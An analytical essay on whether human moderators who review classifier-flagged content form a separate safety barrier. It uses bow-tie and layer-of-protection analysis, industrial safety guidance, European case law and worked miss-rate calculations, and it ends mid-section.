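# Human review as a safety barrier when a classifier decides what reviewers see

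## How classifiers and reviewers are joined, and what counts as a barrier

Content moderation means checking what people post or type on an online service against its rules, and removing material or closing accounts that break them. Large services take in far more than any staff could read, so most combine two checks. A classifier, a machine learning model, scores each item for how likely it is to be harmful or break a rule. A human reviewer then judges some of the items that scored high. AI companies use much the same arrangement to find users who want a chatbot's help with violence or fraud.

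Safety engineers call a control a barrier if it can, by itself, stop a threat from becoming an accident or limit the harm afterwards. They prefer to have several in a row, so that one can fail without disaster. A human reviewer behind a classifier mostly sees what the classifier picked out, so the review usually depends on the classifier having worked. It is not clear that such a review should count as a separate barrier.

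### From score to enforcement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, over several evenings, about the entrances of one particular school. The classifier gives the conversation a score between 0 and 1, say 0.83. If the operator has already set the threshold at 0.70, that score counts as a flag, and the conversation joins the review queue, the ordered list of items waiting for a reviewer. With a score of 0.69, the conversation would not join the queue, and probably nobody at the company would know about it.

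Meta said in November 2024 that it prioritizes content for its reviewers by how much harm it could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes how one such system works. When a reviewer becomes free, software picks a queue that fits the reviewer's language and skills, then hands over the item with the highest value, which it computes from predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review takes. Machine predictions therefore determine both whether an item joins the queue and when it is reviewed. An item that ranks low enough may never be reviewed. In some designs, the reviewer also sees the score and uses it as a guide. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, lists this among the standard arrangements.

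OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how ChatGPT combines automated detection with human review. The detection tools include classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering), hash-matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files) and blocklists. When these tools flag an account or a conversation, trained staff assess it in context, looking at the exchange itself, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses people for this step because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent.

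The reviewer can find that the user broke the rules or may commit violence, escalate the case for more detailed review, dismiss it, or give it low priority. If the offence is bannable, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately, and may also ban their other accounts and look for new ones. The user can appeal. The limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

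OpenAI gives no threshold, count of flags or waiting times, and it does not say whether reviewers see a score. In the April account, trained staff assess what the tools flag, but in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated six days later, the team "may review flagged content". An investigator would need a log to confirm that a person had read a particular flagged conversation, because neither page is enough to establish it.

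### Which items no person sees

The simplest routing is the one in OpenAI's April account, where a person reviews every flag before the company acts. Nobody sees the items below the threshold, and where that threshold falls can depend on staffing more than on harm. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) has a simulation that makes this explicit. If M moderators each review r tweets an hour for h hours, with k people checking each tweet, and V tweets arrive in that time, then the share that people can review is

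p = (M × r × h) / (k × V)

Software ranks all the tweets by score and sends the top share, p, to the moderators. In a hypothetical example, 50 moderators each review 100 tweets an hour for eight hours. If two moderators review each tweet, they cover 20,000 tweets that day. If 10 million tweets arrive that day, the moderators see 0.2% of them.

Many platforms send only doubtful cases to reviewers. *Lost in Moderation* calls this a hybrid or cascade, in which a person sees only content close to the threshold. King and Gotimer (2020), in *How We Review Content*, described a similar arrangement at Facebook, where systems may remove content when they are nearly certain that it breaks the rules, and less certain cases go to the review teams in order of priority. Reviewers in such a system don't see low-scoring items, including any that are harmful. They also don't see very high-scoring items, which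 the system has already acted on, so mistakes there go uncorrected unless somebody complains.

Complaint is the whole of the human part when a platform acts automatically and reviews on appeal. This is no longer a marginal practice. The European Commission keeps a public database of the notices that platforms must issue when they restrict content in the EU, and in a six-month count from 2026 it held about 3.8 billion of them, 43% for fully automated decisions. As European Commission's *API and Schema* shows, each entry has one field for whether a machine found the item and another for how far a machine decided the outcome, so the law already treats finding and deciding as different jobs. Meta is moving the same way. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) has the company cutting back its outside moderators, while under Meta's *Transforming content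 enforcement with AI*, from the same day in March, people keep the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Under review on appeal, a person sees only those removals that the affected user contests. Nobody sees the removals that users accept, and nobody sees anything the classifier let through. (There are exceptions. In the system that *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* covers, some borderline automatic removals join the queue without an appeal.)

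Review can also start without the classifier, when a user reports a post and a person looks at it. The respondents in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) were all Reddit moderators. Some put reports from people ahead of anything a machine had picked out, while others began with posts that automatic filters had held back, to restore those held by mistake. Some user reports never reach a person, because Meta's technology handles them by itself and closes them with or without action. This route also misses harm that nobody reports. Facebook (2019) acknowledged that, in some cases, people are exposed to harm more because content goes undetected and unreported than because removal is slow. The gap must be wider for chatbots, since a private conversation has no bystanders to report it.

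Random sampling is the only route to review that doesn't depend on a score or a complaint. It leaves nearly all items unseen and is used mainly to estimate how much harm the other routes let through. A more expensive alternative is to have the model and a person rate the same items. The person then sees each item regardless of the model's rating, which doesn't happen when flags determine what gets reviewed. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes this as quality control, with items sent to further human raters when the model and the person disagree and the model is confident enough.

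Real services mix these routes, so a human may review one item but not another that arrives a minute later.

### Misses and wrong flags

A miss is a harmful item that the system does not stop. A wrong flag is a harmless item that the classifier flags. Lowering the classifier's threshold reduces misses but produces more wrong flags. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026), a study of proposed changes to posts on a programming site, describes this trade-off for edits that reviewers would reject. A lower threshold puts more of these edits in front of a person but takes more reviewing time, while a higher one saves time but leaves more of them outside the priority group. Wrongly flagged items often resemble harmful ones. In the hate speech study, text that was merely offensive, with profanity but no attack on a protected group, made up on average 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of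 tweets.

When a classifier selects what a reviewer sees, the system can fail to prevent harm at several points. The classifier may score a harmful item below the threshold. A flagged item may wait in the queue until the harm is done. The reviewer may read the item and dismiss it, which is the only one of these failures that is an error of human judgement. Or the reviewer may confirm the item, but the ban fails because the user opens another account.

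Reviewers can correct a classifier's wrong flags by dismissing them, but they cannot correct its misses, because they never see those items. When a platform waits for a reviewer to confirm each flag, a harmful item is stopped only if the classifier flags it and the reviewer agrees. Compared with automatic action at the same threshold, review can therefore add misses but cannot prevent any. It does reduce wrongful removals, which lets the platform set a lower threshold, and that may well reduce misses overall. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* sets design targets that reflect this. A model that filters items before human rating needs a minimum recall (the share of harmful items it catches) and a high specificity (the share of harmless items it correctly leaves out). A model that replaces the raters also needs a minimum precision (the share of its flags that are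 right), and should ideally beat the raters on both precision and recall.

### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers draw barriers on a bow-tie diagram, a method developed in the oil and chemical industries. *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, published in 2018 by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute, is a standard guide. At the center of the diagram is the top event, the moment when people lose control of a hazard. Lines connect it to threats, its possible causes, on the left and to consequences on the right. Prevention barriers sit on the left-hand lines and stop a threat from producing the top event, while mitigation barriers sit on the right-hand lines and reduce the harm once it has happened. For the full consequence to occur, every barrier on the path from threat to consequence must fail or work below its proper strength.

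For the school conversation, the hazard might be a chatbot that can give anyone detailed help. The threat is a user who plans an attack, the top event is that this user gets usable help, and the consequence is the attack. The model's training to refuse such requests sits on the left. Flagging, review, a ban and a call to the police mostly sit on the right, because they happen after the conversation. On a social network that holds a post until a reviewer clears it, flagging and review would sit on the left.

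Whoever draws the diagram decides whether to show the classifier and reviewer as one barrier or two. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sketches the loss of control over a powerful AI agent, with "human-in-the-loop oversight" as a separate mitigation barrier alongside shutdown protocols and a prepared incident response. The sketch doesn't specify what prompts the human to look, which is reasonable at that level of detail.

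The glossary of the bow-tie book suggests treating the classifier and reviewer as a single barrier. An active barrier, one that must do something to work, must contain three functions: detect, decide and act. CCPS and Energy Institute have a category for barriers in which hardware, software and at least one necessary human action share these functions. Review before action fits this category well, because the classifier detects, the reviewer decides, and a ban or removal is the act. Neither the classifier nor the reviewer is a complete barrier alone. The Tripod Foundation's *Useful tools and resources* makes the same point about medicine, where people often treat a diagnosis as a barrier although it usually performs only one of the three functions. A flag that only puts an item in a queue also performs just one of them.

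The number of barriers depends on how cases are routed. A classifier that deletes posts automatically performs all three functions and is a barrier without any reviewer. A person who acts on a neighbour's report relies on detection that doesn't involve the classifier, which looks much more like a second barrier. The two barriers must also be independent, meaning that one's failure neither causes the other's nor makes it more likely. The bow-tie book's example of a shared weakness is underfunding, which can weaken many barriers at once.

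### What an investigator records

After an accident, investigators can use the diagram as a checklist. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1197-2024* (2024), a standard for finding the causes of incidents at the department's sites, includes a table for recording what the barriers were, how each performed, why it failed and how it affected the incident. In the standard's example, a worker's jackhammer hit a 13.2-kilovolt cable. The drawings were preliminary and did not show the cable, and the worker was not wearing suitable protective equipment. Nobody had obtained an indoor excavation permit, because the pipefitters and the planner did not know they needed one. The standard lists the permit as a barrier even though the further checks it would have triggered never took place. Following this example, an investigator could list human review as a barrier even when no reviewer received the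 item, record its performance as "never invoked", and give the classifier's low score as the reason it failed.

An older handbook, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis* (2012), calls for more. The analyst documents how many barriers stood between the threat and the hazard, whether they were independent, so that the others would still work if one failed, and how the analyst observed that independence. An organisation chart that shows the classifier and the reviewer in separate boxes would not meet the last requirement. The handbook also treats later barriers as more significant, because fewer remain behind them. In a moderation system, the most significant barrier would be the reviewer, who also depends most on what happened earlier.

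Tripod Beta, an investigation method from the 1990s, classifies barriers as failed, effective or missing, according to Tripod Foundation's *The Tripod Beta user guide*. Tripod Foundation's *What is Tripod Beta?* explains that for each failure, the investigator identifies the human action or decision that caused it, then the conditions that shaped the decision, and then the organisation that created those conditions. Wolters Kluwer's *Effortlessly organize the evidence*, a guide to software for the method, includes a rarer state, inadequate, for a barrier that worked as designed but could not stop the sequence of events, which points to a design fault. If a reviewer handles every item in the queue competently but the harmful item scored below the threshold for review, the barrier seems to be inadequate or missing, and calling it failed would be hard to defend.

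### One barrier or two

When a harmful item gets through, the remedies an investigator proposes depend on whether they count the classifier and human review as one barrier or two. Suppose the school conversation had scored 0.66, below the threshold of 0.70. An investigator who counts two barriers concludes that both failed and will probably recommend better training for reviewers, among other remedies, even though no reviewer saw the conversation. An investigator who counts one barrier concludes that it failed at detection and recommends a lower threshold, a better classifier, or a route to a person that bypasses the classifier.

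Now suppose the classifier gave the conversation a score of 0.83 and a reviewer dismissed it. If the classifier and the reviewer count as two barriers, the classifier worked and the reviewer failed, so the remedy is to retrain or replace the reviewer. If they count as one barrier, the investigator has to ask how much of the conversation the reviewer could see, whether the score was shown with it, and how many wrong flags the reviewer had already cleared that day. The remedy may then be to change the review queue.

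Counting the classifier and the reviewer as one barrier can also mislead. If the reviewer read the entire conversation without seeing any score, had plenty of time and still judged it harmless, then a separate human judgement failed, and adjusting the classifier won't fix that. The count also affects how safe the operator believes the system is after a failure, because an operator that thinks it has two barriers will expect the second to hold while it fixes the first.

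## What safety standards and courts require of a separate human check

Chemical plants and fuel depots have relied for decades on sensors that alert human operators. The engineers who write safety guidance for these sites have had to decide how much protection to attribute to the sensor, the operator, and the valve the operator closes. Most of their reasoning also applies to a classifier and a reviewer. Courts later faced a similar question when companies that had refused someone credit or ended someone's work argued that a human, not the software, had made the decision.

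### Effective, independent and auditable

*Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017), published before the book itself, lists the three criteria for a barrier that the book's committee settled on. A barrier must be effective enough to do its job alone, independent of the threat and of the other barriers against that threat, and auditable, meaning someone can check that it exists and works.

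The same paper sorts active barriers by whether machines or people detect, decide and act. Machines can perform all three functions, as when a pressure sensor, a logic controller and a shutdown valve work together. People and machines can share them, as when an alarm sounds and an operator decides to close the valve. A person can also perform all three. In the committee's example, an operator notices a leak while walking around the plant, decides to shut down and presses the stop button. The equivalents in moderation are automatic removal, review of flagged items, and a moderator who comes across a harmful post while browsing and deletes it.

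Manton and colleagues rank all-machine barriers as usually the strongest, followed by mixed barriers and then all-human ones. That ranking may not hold for moderation, because telling a threat from a joke takes interpretation that closing a valve at a set pressure does not.

In *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, McGrath, Manton and colleagues (2017) describe a plant where a detector senses flammable gas, an operator assesses the reading and an emergency shutdown follows. They recommend drawing this as one barrier, not three, because a diagram with too many barriers may lead workers to believe that the accident can never happen. The example corresponds closely to classifier-led moderation, with the detector as the classifier, the operator's assessment as the review, and the shutdown as the ban or removal.

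The comparison is imperfect because a plant operator who doubts a gas reading can often check another instrument, while a reviewer may have little besides the text the classifier has already scored. Reviewers who also see the user's history and the surrounding conversation, as OpenAI's staff do, have a better chance of correcting a wrong flag.

### What makes something a safeguard

*The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017) summarizes a white paper published by Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF). Every control needs an owner, a way to audit it, and a link to a requirement in the organisation's management system. A barrier must also be able to prevent the accident on its own, and its parts must be specific to the threat and independent of other protections against it. Safeguards, such as training and supervision,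 support a barrier but don't meet these further conditions.

One of the white paper's examples is a crane with an overload alarm. The barrier is "Overload alarm and Operator response", and the driver's response is only one element of it. Under that element's own performance standard, the driver should understand the alarm within one second of hearing it, be able to stop the crane within three, and be able to tell before lifting anything whether the alarm works.

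It would be hard to write such a standard for a reviewer, because the crane driver isn't supposed to judge whether to stop, while a reviewer is there to exercise judgement. It would be even harder to require reviewers to notice when an alarm has stopped working. If a classifier stops recognising one kind of threat, the reviewer sees fewer flags of that kind, just as they would if fewer people were making such threats.

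McLeod and Randle add that an organisation unwilling to spend the time and money to assure a barrier must accept that it has only a safeguard. By this standard, human review could stop counting as part of a barrier after a budget cut, even if the software and written procedure stayed the same.

### A different person or a different time

INERIS, the French national institute for industrial risks, has a more explicit test of independence. *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (Miché and Périnet, 2009) describes the institute's method, which covers verification barriers, where someone checks that conditions are safe before a dangerous activity begins, and compensation barriers, where someone notices that things are going wrong and intervenes. In both cases, the person and the equipment they use must be independent of whatever caused the accident sequence. If they aren't, the evaluation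 stops and the barrier receives no credit.

A verification can be independent because a different person does it, which Miché and Périnet call organisational independence, or because it belongs to a different work sequence from the original task, which they call independence in time. An operator who rechecks their own work while still doing it has neither kind of independence.

INERIS restricts when analysts can count two human barriers in the same scenario. If both barriers serve the same safety function and share an operator or a technical element, such as a valve or a means of communication, the analyst may credit only the weaker one. The same logic applies to a classifier and a reviewer. If review cannot start until the classifier flags something, the classifier is a shared element, even though the reviewer is a separate agent who works later and may reason very differently.

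*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance from 2009, shows why a second person may add nothing. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* considers a worker who must open a valve and a colleague who checks the work, and takes three possible errors separately:

- The worker forgets to open the valve. If finishing the task is what prompts the check, nobody asks the colleague to look.
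- The worker opens the wrong valve. If the worker also tells the colleague which valve to inspect, or both use the same faulty information, the colleague will probably repeat the mistake.
- The worker opens the right valve only partway. The colleague helps only if something can alert them that did not alert the worker.

All three have counterparts in moderation. A classifier that scores a harmful conversation below the threshold is like the worker who forgets, because nothing prompts the check. A classifier that highlights a harmless passage in a long conversation, so that the reviewer judges only that passage, is like the worker who points to the wrong valve. The half-open valve is like an ambiguous message, which the reviewer can judge better than the model only with more context, knowledge or time than the model had.

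The guidance also warns that a worker may take less care because someone will check the work afterwards. The people who build and tune a classifier can likewise become less careful when they know that human review follows it.

### An operator answering an alarm

Process engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to assign numbers to barriers, which bow-tie diagrams do not do. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous cause arises, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each independent protection layer fails when needed. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) requires each layer to be independent of the cause and of the other layers, capable of doing the job, maintained, and validated to have the failure probability that the analyst chose.

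Suppose 20 users a year try to plan an attack with a chatbot. A safety layer that fails a tenth of the time lets through two of them a year on average. A second layer with the same failure rate reduces that to 0.2 a year, or one every five years, if it fails independently of the first.

Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, thinks analysts' biggest mistake may be misjudging where an independent protection layer (IPL) begins and ends. He recalls hazard studies that listed a safeguard as "PAHH-702", the label of a high-pressure alarm, though an alarm doesn't lower the pressure. He argues that the entry should be the operator's response to alarm PAHH-702 by closing manual valve 703, and that the layer includes the sensor, everyone who might be on shift, and the valve. He also asks whether a tree branch has grown through the valve's wheel, which could prevent the operator from closing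 it. Listing "content classifier" among a chatbot's protections makes the same mistake if the classifier only adds conversations to a queue.

The analyst adds the failure probabilities of the parts within a layer, because the failure of any one part defeats the layer, and multiplies the failure probabilities of separate layers. Suppose a classifier misses 8% of harmful conversations and reviewers wrongly dismiss 5% of the harmful ones that reach them. If the analyst treats the two as one layer, the combined miss rate is 8% plus 5% of the remaining 92%, or about 12.6%. Treating them as two layers and multiplying gives 0.4%, which understates the miss rate by a factor of about thirty.

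Analysts usually assign a failure probability of 0.1 to an operator's response to an alarm. Under the British fuel-storage guidance, they may not claim a lower probability for an ordinary alarm, even if one of its components is more reliable. Claiming a lower probability requires a formal assessment of the equipment and of the operator's four sub-tasks: observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning a response and carrying it out. The guidance also endorses a rule that analysts may not claim a failure probability below 0.01 for any safety function that includes an operator.

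For moderation, a failure probability of 0.1 is closer to a best case than a default. That figure applies when someone is always present, has practised the response, and hears a clear, high-priority alarm. Miché and Périnet quote the same 0.1 for alarm response, but put the failure probability of a person acting under stress at between 0.5 and 1. Their own method starts a human barrier at a confidence level of 2, which corresponds to a hundredfold reduction in risk, and subtracts points for poor conditions in detection, diagnosis and action. If the signal is hard to pick out among others, or the operator has too many tasks at once, the barrier loses both points and gets no credit. Middling conditions in two of the three functions have the same effect. A reviewer with a long queue, a brief excerpt and a vague policy could easily score zero.

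The rule on shared sensors is stricter still. In the British guidance, an alarm function has four elements: the sensor, the device that announces the alarm, the operator, and the final element, such as a valve. If any of these is shared with another layer or with whatever started the accident, the alarm gets no credit in a simple analysis. To claim partial credit, an analyst needs a more detailed study, such as a fault tree, and must show that the operator could have done the job without the failed component.

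The 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England prompted much of this guidance. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a tank's level sensor failed, so the operator never got the high-level alarm. A separate safety switch, meant to stop the flow at the highest level, also failed. The tank overflowed, and the fire led to losses of about £1 billion. The switch was a second layer because it did not rely on the failed sensor. The operator could respond only if the sensor triggered the alarm, so it would make little sense to record the lack of response as an independent human failure. A reviewer who never sees an item because a classifier missed it is in the operator's position. In moderation, the closest thing to the switch is a route such as user reports, which can bring an item to a person whatever its classifier score.

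Analysts haven't always followed these rules. After Buncefield, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined in detail seven of the 15 studies that fuel-storage companies had submitted to the British regulator. Some studies were inconsistent in how they handled dependence between the causes of an accident and the layers against it. Others split a cause into several components and assumed that each was independent, which may have made accidents look unrealistically rare. Moderation teams that count their own protections informally are unlikely to do better than these specialists, who had published guidance and were writing for a regulator.

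### Rival ways to count

Engineers disagree about how much credit to give a human as a layer of protection. Some companies give none, partly because human error rates are hard to estimate and measure, according to *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs*. By contrast, *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) argues that a human response can be a great safeguard because people can diagnose false alarms and so avoid needless shutdowns. Platforms employ reviewers for much the same reason. But a reviewer's ability to correct wrong flags is no reason to credit them with catching what the classifier missed.

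For misses, the guidance mostly supports counting the classifier and reviewer as one barrier, because the barrier fails if detection, decision or action fails. Counting them together can hide how much a good reviewer contributes. In *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book*, a companion paper on the bow-tie book, Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017) treat a tank alarm and the operator's response as a single barrier, but insist that operators prevent far more overflows than they risk causing.

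An investigator could instead count two barriers and give the second reduced credit. INERIS does something similar for repeated checks before a dangerous activity. In its example, a production operator measures the acidity of a mixture before a reaction starts, and the company's laboratory then measures it again. The second measurement raises the confidence level by at most one step, because colleagues who trust each other may check less carefully. Reduced credit seems fair when both people test the mixture, and it would also suit a platform where the classifier and a reviewer each assess every item. It does not suit a platform where reviewers see only flagged items, which is like sending the laboratory a sample only when the operator has already found something wrong.

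A third possibility is to count the classifier as a complete barrier and human review as a safeguard that maintains it. This works best when the classifier removes content by itself and reviewers handle appeals, check samples or correct the labels used in training. If the classifier can only flag content, it isn't a barrier by itself, and the reviewer is part of the barrier rather than a safeguard for it.

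The choice becomes harder when reviewers can also find items without the classifier. Reading more of an account that the classifier has flagged doesn't count, because the flag prompted it. But if reviewers spend an hour a day looking through unflagged conversations, they detect, decide and act without the classifier, like a plant operator who finds a leak on a walk-around. On the one-barrier reading, that search is a second barrier. It has to be a formal duty with records, since the British guidance gives no significant credit to checks that people do out of habit. Dowell similarly writes that, for a wall built to contain spills, an analyst cannot assume that "a random passerby" will notice the liquid in time. INERIS's rule on shared operators would also limit the credit if the same reviewers work the queue and do the search, as would a shared tool for banning users.

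Even a well-run search may not be effective enough to count as a barrier. If reviewers read one unflagged conversation in 10,000, a conversation the classifier missed has a 0.01% chance of reaching them. To qualify for the usual credit of 0.1, they would have to find and stop about nine in ten of the harmful conversations the classifier missed. On a large service, unaided search is independent but covers far too little traffic to be a barrier, so it is more accurately called a safeguard. On a small forum whose moderators read every post, it could be a barrier. An investigator who prefers to count two barriers with reduced credit reaches the same conclusion, because the credit for the second depends on how much of the traffic people read.

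### The systems-theory objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects counting barriers at all. In her view, bow ties and similar tools are based on the assumption that accidents come from chains of failures, which barriers interrupt. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that many modern accidents happen although every component works as its designers intended. She treats safety as a control problem. People and software act on a model of the system's state, and accidents follow when that model is wrong or the controls are too weak to keep the system within safe limits.

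Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance, and while they warmed up the reactors, an unforeseen chemical reaction produced gas. Liquid in a connected vessel then rose above its limit, and an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. Closing the outlet also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and a reactor exploded. None of the protective devices had failed. The operators kept adding heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and nobody had told them how fast the temperature was rising.

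In a similar moderation case, managers might set a threshold that produces as many flags as the staff can read. The classifier scores a dangerous conversation at 0.66, just under the threshold, roughly as one would expect from its training, and the reviewers clear their queue on time. Leveson would ask who set the threshold, what they believed about conversations just below it, and what feedback could have corrected them, rather than whether one barrier or two failed. Reviewers who also find items unaided would matter chiefly because they show the managers what the classifier misses. Even one conversation in 10,000 could be enough to provide this feedback.

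McLeod and Randle reply that a bow tie makes no assumption about how accidents happen. It only records that some controls can block the path to harm, whatever the mechanism, and an analyst could build one from the results of Leveson's own method. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) is an attempt to extend the diagram in this direction. The reply answers the charge that bow ties require a simple chain of causes, but it is less convincing about Moerdijk, where one protective device defeated another. Moderation has such interactions too, and a count of barriers does not show them. For example, lowering the classifier's threshold improves detection but lengthens the queue, and tired reviewers may then dismiss more of what the classifier finds. Still, an operator that has just missed a threat needs to know whether another barrier would have caught it. Leveson's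 method better explains why the arrangement was weak, but an investigator who uses it can still report that there was only one barrier.

### When a score becomes the decision

In Europe, legal disputes have arisen over whether a person took any real part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can stay outside the article by having a human decide, but it is hard to say how much the human must do.

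The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. It argued that it made no decisions, because any harm to the applicant came from the lender's independent decision. National Law Review reported that the court rejected this argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract.

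Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two parts of the court's reasoning that bear on reviewers. The court considered what happened in practice, where a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It also saw a risk of circumvention, because if the score were only a preparatory step, the applicant would have no protection under Article 22 against the agency that produced it.

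In moderation, the classifier is like the agency and the reviewer is like the bank. If reviewers confirm nearly every flag, a banned user could argue that the flag was the decision. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and the court was worried about a gap between them that may not exist when one company runs both the classifier and the review. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, since reviewers may confirm 98% of flags because they defer to the classifier or because 98% of the flags are right.

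A Dutch case from the same year is closer to moderation. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems picked up signs of fraud. The company said that members of a specialist risk team had investigated, and that its internal rules required two employees to agree before it closed an account. A district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling because, despite the two-employee rule, Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. For instance, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had.

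The EU's AI Act requires a second human check only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a database, and not for ordinary content moderation. Under Article 14(5), the organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule where it would be disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most likely uses. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

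Article 14(5) separates the two people from each other more clearly than it separates them from the machine, since both start from the match that the software proposed. If the software matches a stranger to a suspect who looks very like him, both people may make the same mistake for the same reason. Elsewhere, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but being aware of a bias is a weaker protection than having different information.

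### Where the legal and engineering tests differ

The legal rules protect people a machine has acted on, such as an applicant given a low score, a driver whose account was closed, or a stranger whose face produced a match. These rules address wrong flags but not missed threats, which worry safety engineers at least as much. A platform could have two expert reviewers examine every flag for an hour and satisfy any court that humans had made the decision, yet still have no second barrier against a conversation that scored 0.66 and was never flagged.

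If the accident were a wrongful ban, engineers would instead count the classifier's wrong flag as the cause and the reviewer as the barrier. The reviewer would be an independent barrier only if they did not rely on whatever had misled the classifier, which is a reason to be careful about showing them the score. The engineering and legal tests nearly agree here, because a reviewer who merely adopts the score fails INERIS's test and also risks failing the one in the Uber case. However, under Article 22 a decision either was or was not solely automated, while a LOPA analyst can give a careful reviewer more credit than a hurried one.

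Safety standards and courts agree most on the need for proof. An engineer gives no credit to a check without records, and the Dutch court gave Uber little credit for a procedure that the company could not show was substantive. An operator that wants credit for its reviewers in either setting would need to show what they saw, how long they had, what they knew, and how often they overruled the machine.

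## The probability that both checks fail

Suppose people have 1,000 harmful conversations with a chatbot. The classifier misses 10% of them, so 100 never reach a reviewer. It flags the other 900, and reviewers wrongly clear 10% of those, or 90. In total, 190 conversations get through, a miss rate of 19%. Now suppose the classifier and a reviewer each examine all 1,000, and either can stop a conversation. If their errors are unrelated, only 10 conversations get past both, a miss rate of 1%.

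### Why misses add up

Let m be the classifier's miss rate and r the share of harmful flagged items that reviewers clear. A harmful item gets through if the classifier misses it, which has probability m. It also gets through if the classifier flags it, with probability 1 − m, and a reviewer then clears it, with probability r. Both can't happen to the same item, so the probabilities add:

miss rate = m + (1 − m)r

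Layer-of-protection analysts use this sum for the parts of a single layer. It is valid without assuming independence, as long as r is measured on harmful items that the classifier flagged.

Even if reviewers never made a mistake, so that r was zero, the miss rate would still be m. In the example, perfect reviewers would cut the miss rate from 19% to 10%, but no lower. Doctors face the same limit when they give a second test only to patients whose first test was positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that a patient with a false negative on the first test doesn't get the second, however sensitive it is.

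Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a more general equation. They studied software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader:

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(reader fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". A reader still looks at an unmarked film and may find the cancer. Suppose the software fails to mark 10% of cancers, and readers overlook half of the unmarked cancers and 10% of the marked ones. The overall miss rate is then 14%. But a reviewer who works from a queue of flagged items never sees the ones the classifier misses, so P(reader fails | machine fails) is 1 and the equation becomes m + (1 − m)r.

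Some models leave out r. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which covers how to set thresholds and review budgets, assumes that reviewers are always right. This omission matters less when m is large, as it was in the simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. At reported staffing levels, the share of hateful tweets that reached a reviewer ranged from about 1% in Spanish to 25% in German, so even perfect reviewers would have missed nearly all of the hateful tweets in Spanish and three quarters of those in German. The simulation had three people check each tweet, probably more than platforms use, so the same staff could cover more tweets in practice.

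A small sample from the social network Bluesky supports the same conclusion. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), human annotators found 27 harmful posts in a random sample. Ten were in categories that Bluesky's moderation service labels automatically, and it had labelled six of these. Missing four of ten would put m at about 40% for the automatic categories, though ten posts are far too few for a precise figure. According to the study, the other 17 went unlabelled because moderators mostly see posts that someone has reported or a system has surfaced.

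When the classifier's error rate m is 40% and the reviewers' error rate r is 10%, the overall miss rate is 46%. Halving r lowers it to 43%, while halving m lowers it to 28%.

Overlap between the classifier's errors and the reviewers' lowers the overall miss rate when reviewers see only flagged items, but raises it when both check everything. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of harmful items, and reviewers would also miss 10% if they saw everything. When reviewers see only flagged items, the overall miss rate is 10% if both would miss the same items, because reviewers then catch every harmful item that is flagged. It is 20% if their errors never coincide. When both check everything, an item gets through only if both miss it, so the rate is 10% with complete overlap and zero with none. With complete overlap, the two arrangements miss exactly the same items, so having reviewers check the unflagged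 items too catches nothing more.

### Adding a second route

Reports from users can bring a reviewer some of the items that the classifier missed. If users report a share u of those, and reviewers clear reported items as often as flagged ones, then

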